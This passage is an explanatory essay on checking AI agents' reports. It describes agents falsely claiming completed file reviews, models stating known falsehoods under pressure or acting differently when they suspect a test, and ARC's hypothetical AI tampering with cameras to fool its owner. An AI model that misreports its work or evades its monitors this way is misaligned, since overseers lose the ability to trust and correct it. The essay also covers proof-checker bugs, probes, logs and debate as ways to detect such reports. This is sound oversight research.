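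If an overseer asks an agent whether it really read everything and the agent admits that it didn't, the admission is weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, 15 of the 17 people asked about this tendency had experienced it. If a challenged agent retracted 95% of its false claims but also 60% of its true ones (invented figures), a false claim would be only about 1.6 times as likely to be retracted as a true one. Yang and colleagues checked 395 claims that agents had conceded against the agents' records, and for 56 of them the records did not establish what state the work had been in. A challenge is still useful if it makes the agent open the file and quote from it, because the overseer can check the quotation.

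### Developers' own figures and training for honesty

Developers now report this behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its helpers' claims without verifying them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim that it has completed a task. However, the model is "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

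In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must summarize the record of a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. The company blog Digital Applied (2026) reports the results from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement is large, but it reflects everything Anthropic changed between the models, not only training for honesty.

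Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews for Smyth and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. In Anthropic's test, the failures are in the record that the model has to summarise. In the file reviews, the agent had to keep track of what it had not read over a long task, with nothing in front of it to show the gap. An overseer can therefore expect a model like Fable 5 to report a failed test more reliably than a file it did not open.

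A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that affect a choice, in 43% of Anthropic's audit conversations with it. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so its audits could make the model look more or less honest than it is in ordinary use.

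Some agents already report their gaps well. In one of its proof reviews, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the number from each folder and described the largest unread group as the main gap in its account. Newer models also did better in the research papers. The benchmark's judge put the rate of mismatches between paper and code at 0% for GPT-6 Astra, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 56% to 84% for the six weakest agents.

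OpenAI tried to correct o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete file reviews, about half the time with an explicit false claim. Smyth and colleagues did not run an earlier OpenAI model on the same tasks, so the training may have reduced the rate. The tasks in their study were also possible to complete, and training an agent to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it stopped early.

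## Checks that do not depend on the AI's word

If an agent would send the same report whether or not it had read the engineer's 240 proofs, the engineer can find out whether it read them only from evidence that the agent's choice of words cannot affect.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this problem into a thought experiment for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems safe. An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so the AI decides what to do:

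1. A model called the predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. Another model, which has learned from people's judgments, scores how good the predicted footage looks.
3. The AI compares many sequences and carries out the one with the best score.

The owner can't follow the more complicated plans, so people judge them by the camera footage. A plan that stops a thief can produce the same footage as one that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal or tampers with the camera.

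Choosing plans by their footage makes the footage weaker evidence that the diamond is safe. Suppose 1,000 plans would keep the diamond safe and show it on camera, while ten would lose the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still appeared. A plan picked at random would keep the diamond safe 99% of the time. But if the fake footage looks slightly better, perhaps because no thief appears in it, a search for the best footage will always pick one of the ten.

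Christiano and colleagues at ARC thought it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they didn't want to rely on them. A thief has to defeat each camera separately, whereas an AI that chooses its plan by what all the cameras will show can defeat them together. The cameras' agreement is then much weaker evidence, as was the agreement between the message, the call and the emails in the Fideuram fraud. Extra sensors might still be enough for a particular AI, but ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. It also thought it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the AI guarding it.

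The owner could refuse to use an AI whose plans nobody understands, but Christiano and colleagues argue that if such systems work well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them.

### Asking the predictor

The predictor can work out what a tampered camera will show only if its calculations somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a part of the model that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

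Such training could produce a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information into human terms, or a human simulator, which answers with whatever a person would believe after watching the footage.

| What happens | What a person watching believes | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief visibly takes it | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
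| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

Training uses cases like the first two rows, where both reporters score perfectly, so nobody can tell from the scores which one training has produced. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. Giving people more time or an AI assistant would reduce the mistakes, but the two reporters would still give different answers about any plan that fooled people despite this help. ARC argues only that nobody has a good reason to rule out a human simulator, not that training must produce one.

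The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later proposed examining the reason for a prediction, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Ordinarily, the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because the diamond is there. If it expects the same picture for a different reason, the owner should get a warning. The owner then doesn't have to trust the AI's answer, but a new, legitimate way of stopping a thief could also trigger the warning. The method also requires a precise test of whether two predictions have the same reason, and ARC presented the idea as unfinished research.

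### How a proof checker works

The owner of the vault can see the diamond only through equipment that the AI can affect. A mathematical proof doesn't have this problem because it contains everything needed to judge it, no matter who wrote it or why.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows. In Lean, a widely used system, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a programming language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, stresses that users need to trust only this kernel, not him or the software that helps write proofs.

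One of his examples is a proof that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.

1. If n is odd, then n × n = (2k + 1) × (2k + 1) = 4k² + 4k + 1.
2. This equals 2 × (2k² + 2k) + 1.
3. The result has the form required by the definition, with 2k² + 2k in place of k, so n × n is odd.

The author had to think of the expression 2k² + 2k, but the kernel only has to multiply it out. This difference in effort grows with the length of the proof. If an author could make ten different moves at each of 50 steps, there would be 10^50 possible sequences to search, but a checker would need to examine only the 50 steps the author submitted.

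The kernel checks only the proof, so it rejects a bad proof even when the statement is true. In another of de Moura's examples, someone tries to prove that 3 is odd by giving k = 2 as the solution to 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel rejects this because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's Claude model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper setting out the argument.

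The code has 17 million lines. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. Yet the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof the next day, after volunteers had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, where experts had examined it.
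- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in less than half an hour.

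Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a Claude model helped check a proof that Claude had helped find. This would be a serious weakness if the evidence were Claude's opinion of the proof. But other people ran the same programs on their own machines, and their results would have contradicted a false report.

A proof that nobody has read can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean proofs to claim a result before they write an explanation.

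### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* notes that it is easy to write a complicated formula, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. An author can also redefine the whole numbers or addition so that a familiar-looking statement means something else.

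Honest authors make such mistakes too. In January 2026, Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) examined a formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Its author had set no condition on the region where a solution must hold, so someone could choose an empty region, where any requirement that applies at every point is automatically satisfied.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 proofs that two AI systems had produced for a standard collection of problems. Lean's kernel accepted every proof, but an automatic comparison of meaning suggested that 15.2% of the formal statements in one part of the collection did not match the original problems. The comparison is imperfect, although its result was close to the rate that human experts found in another study. For these problems, the kernel's acceptance was excellent evidence that the formal statement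 was true but much weaker evidence that the original problem had been solved.

People can catch this error because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. With a tool called comparator, someone the reader trusts writes the statement, the AI supplies the proof, and the tool checks that the proof is of exactly that statement. In de Moura's example, the task is to choose a number named "large" and prove that it is greater than 37. The answer 38 passes, so someone who wants a number in the billions has to say so in the statement.

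### The Collatz "disproof"

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and the checker Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

The disproof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, not a flaw in the logic the kernel implements. De Moura explained the error in an August postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. For one complicated kind of definition, the kernel failed to check a part that disappeared during processing. Someone could use this gap to prove a contradiction, and because any statement follows from a contradiction in standard logic, they could then get the kernel to accept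 a "proof" of anything. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), Comparator did not protect against this bug because the fault was in Lean's kernel, not in the statement. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently, checked the part that Lean's kernel missed. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

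A third checker, lean4lean, had the same gap as the official kernel because its developers had adapted that part of the kernel's code. Its agreement with the kernel was therefore no evidence that this proof was valid. Nanoda was designed separately, so the false proof had to exploit a second bug to pass it. Separately written checkers still give less protection when someone searches for a proof that triggers a bug in each of them.

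Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, but that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked. Lean's developers now encourage people to write more checkers, and 36 are available for comparison. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. Someone has to check that proof too, but only once, and several different programs can do it.

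Lean displays marks beside theorems it has accepted, but these marks can mislead even when the kernel works. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bogus proof that received these marks because two ways of running the same calculation gave different answers. One way relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and a list of the proof's axioms reveals that reliance. Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, which had the flaw, for the Riemann proof. That proof was unaffected because its axiom list contains only the three standard axioms.

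### Logs and reruns

Most of what AI agents do has no formal proof. An overseer can't prove mathematically that a payments program is ready for release or that a summary of 500 customer complaints is fair, but can still look for evidence that did not come from the agent.

When an agent opens a file or runs a test, the software around it carries out the command and can record it in a log. An overseer should keep this log where the agent has no permission to write. The log is then more trustworthy than the agent's own notes, just as the bank's ledger is more trustworthy than the tenant's screenshot in the dispute over rent. Smyth and colleagues needed this kind of record to discover which files their agents had never opened.

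A log can disprove an agent's claim that it read a file, but it is weak evidence that the agent reviewed the file carefully. Suppose careful reviewers always open the file, and so do 80% of careless ones. A log entry showing that the agent opened the file is then only 1.25 times as likely if the review was careful as if it was careless.

An overseer can also repeat the work. If an agent reports that a program passed 225 tests, an engineer can rerun them on a clean machine. The people who compiled the Riemann proof did this on a larger scale, and they could compare their exported files exactly because the same code should produce the same file every time. Many experiments involve chance, though, so a rerun may give 81% where the original gave 82%. The person repeating the experiment should decide beforehand how much difference to tolerate.

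A rerun exposes an invented result but not an honest mistake in the method, because a program that measures the wrong thing will measure it again. Reruns also cost about as much as the original work, which rules out repeating a large training run in full. If the developer saves the model's state every hour, an overseer could instead repeat one hour chosen at random.

### How many spot checks are enough

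Random checks are cheaper. Suppose an agent makes a large number of claims and 5% of them are false. A randomly chosen claim is true with probability 0.95, so the chance that 45 random checks find only true claims is:

0.95^45 = 0.099

The checks therefore have a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim. In general, n checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the share of claims that are false.

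| Share of claims that are false | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 21 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

These numbers barely depend on how many claims there are. Forty-five checks work as well for a million claims as for 10,000, and slightly better for a small set. If the agent was wrong about 12 of the engineer's 240 proofs, 45 checks would find at least one of them about 92% of the time. The engineer should draw the sample at random after the agent submits its report, so that the agent can't predict which proofs will be checked.

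If 5% of claims are false, checking 45 at random has about a 10% chance of finding no errors. If only one in 1,000 is false, that chance rises to about 96%. Spot checks that find no errors are therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness but poor protection against a single disastrous error. If one false claim among 10,000 would ruin the company, 45 checks have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it.

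The calculation also assumes that the checker will recognise every false claim they check. If they recognise only half, the engineer needs 91 checks instead of 45, and if they recognise none, no number of checks will help.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims. People can check 900 of them, and all 900 are true. Nobody can check the other 100, and half of those are false. Overall, 5% of the claims are false, but every spot check will pass, no matter how many claims people check. The checks are evidence about the other 100 only if the agent is equally reliable on both kinds of claim. A human simulator would not be, because it answers correctly when people can check and otherwise gives the answer they would believe.

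### Attested runs

An overseer may also need to know which model did the work and on what data. Hardware attestation can supply signed evidence of this without relying on the model's or the developer's account. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces such evidence for training, testing and chat sessions on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The system slowed common operations by less than 11%.

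The researchers' main difficulty was that training data is often too large for the processor's protected memory, and a training program reads it in random order. An ordinary hash depends on the order of the records, so they used one that the system can update after each record and that gives the same result in any order. The resulting report covers the data the program read, the operation it performed and the model it produced, without disclosing confidential data to the person checking it.

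If a developer announces a test score, such a report can show that the named model earned it on the named test. But the researchers assumed that nobody would physically attack the hardware or exploit information that leaks from it, so their result does not cover attacks like TEE.fail.

Attestation also does not show whether the work was done well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attested records for a public agency that uses AI to score grant applications. A rejected applicant could have an auditor confirm that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on an unaltered application. Bicakci stresses that this would not show that the score was fair.

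### Readings from inside the model

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple statistical model that learns to predict something from these activations, such as whether the agent is about to misreport its work. A probe does not depend on the agent being truthful, which makes it a practical counterpart to ARC's reporter.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained probes on 3,210 runs by agents based on three small open models. In some runs, the researchers made the task impossible, for example by withholding a file, so they knew that any report of success was false. They found 940 such reports. The probe combined activations from the start of the task, the most recent steps and the final report.

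The researchers compared the probe with AI judges that assessed the runs. They measured how often each method gave a randomly chosen false report a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one. On average, the probe's rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the best judge's. When the probe gave a high score during a task, the system prompted the agent to review its evidence, which cut the number of false reports by an average of 40.6%.

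The largest of the three models had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the result may not carry over to leading commercial models. Customers of those models usually can't see the activations and would have to trust the developer's reading of them. The probe also learned only from cases where the researchers knew the truth. It worked on kinds of task it had not seen in training, which is encouraging, but people knew the answers to those tasks too. It is still uncertain how well the probe detects a false claim that nobody can check, just as it is uncertain which reporter ARC's training would produce.

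### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate uses a second AI to find what a human overseer would miss. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. If one AI argues that an 11,500-line payments program is safe, the other might point to a line that charges customers twice, so that the judge has to understand only that line.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so the judges did not have to depend entirely on the debaters' word.

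Long arguments are harder to settle this way. A case for a false conclusion may consist of hundreds of plausible steps, with an error that neither debater can locate, so the honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge why. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by having one model break its claim into smaller ones while the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent if the answer is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change it. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any one step is slightly wrong may not meet this condition. The theorem also assumes ideal players, so it may not hold for current models debating before a tired human judge.

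### When copies of a model agree

If an engineer asks five copies of one model to review the same proof, five approvals may be no stronger evidence than one, because the copies may overlook the same errors. Suppose the model always approves correct proofs and approves 30% of faulty ones. If the copies' mistakes were independent, all five would approve only 0.24% of faulty proofs, so unanimous approval would be about 410 times as likely for a correct proof as for a faulty one (the likelihood ratio). If the copies all overlook the same errors, the ratio is 3.3, the same as for a single approval.

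Copies of a model have learned the same things from the same data, so the truth is probably much closer to the lower figure. Because repeated runs can differ by chance, running the model several times catches some random mistakes, but it does little about an error that every copy has learned. For the same reason, when Smyth and colleagues' AI judge gives the same verdict on a review eight times, this shows that the judge is consistent but not that it is accurate.

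Models from different companies provide somewhat better evidence, but they learn from much of the same public text. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested tended to miss the same fake photographs. An engineer gets stronger evidence by combining checks that fail for different reasons, such as having a model review the work, rerunning the tests and having a person read a few random files.

### Whether an AI can send a costly signal

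A tailored letter used to be informative because writing one took a weak applicant more effort than a strong one. An AI agent's visible effort isn't informative in the same way. The agent can lengthen a report by generating a few thousand more words, and it can open every file without examining any of them closely. The extra computing time is the same whether its conclusions are true or false, and its owner pays for it.

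Penalties are also hard to apply to an AI agent. A copy that stops running when the task ends has no later income or reputation to lose. Its developer may retrain or withdraw the model after a false report, but that prospect makes a report more credible only if it changes how the agent behaves, and an overseer can't tell from the report whether it does.

The company that sells the agent can send a costly signal that the agent is reliable. Suppose the company promises to pay €1,000 for every false claim found in 45 random checks, and expects a profit of €1,000 on the contract before any such payments. If 5% of the agent's claims are false, the company expects to pay €2,250 and should decline these terms. If 0.5% are false, it expects to pay €225 and can accept them. The customer can learn something about the agent from the guarantee, because the company would expect to lose money by guaranteeing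 an unreliable one. The guarantee works only for claims that somebody can check, and only if the company can be made to pay.

A proof can provide the same assurance without a penalty for lying. If the checker is sound and the statement is the intended one, no amount of money or effort will produce a valid proof of something false. The proof is just as reliable if an honest sender found it in a minute.
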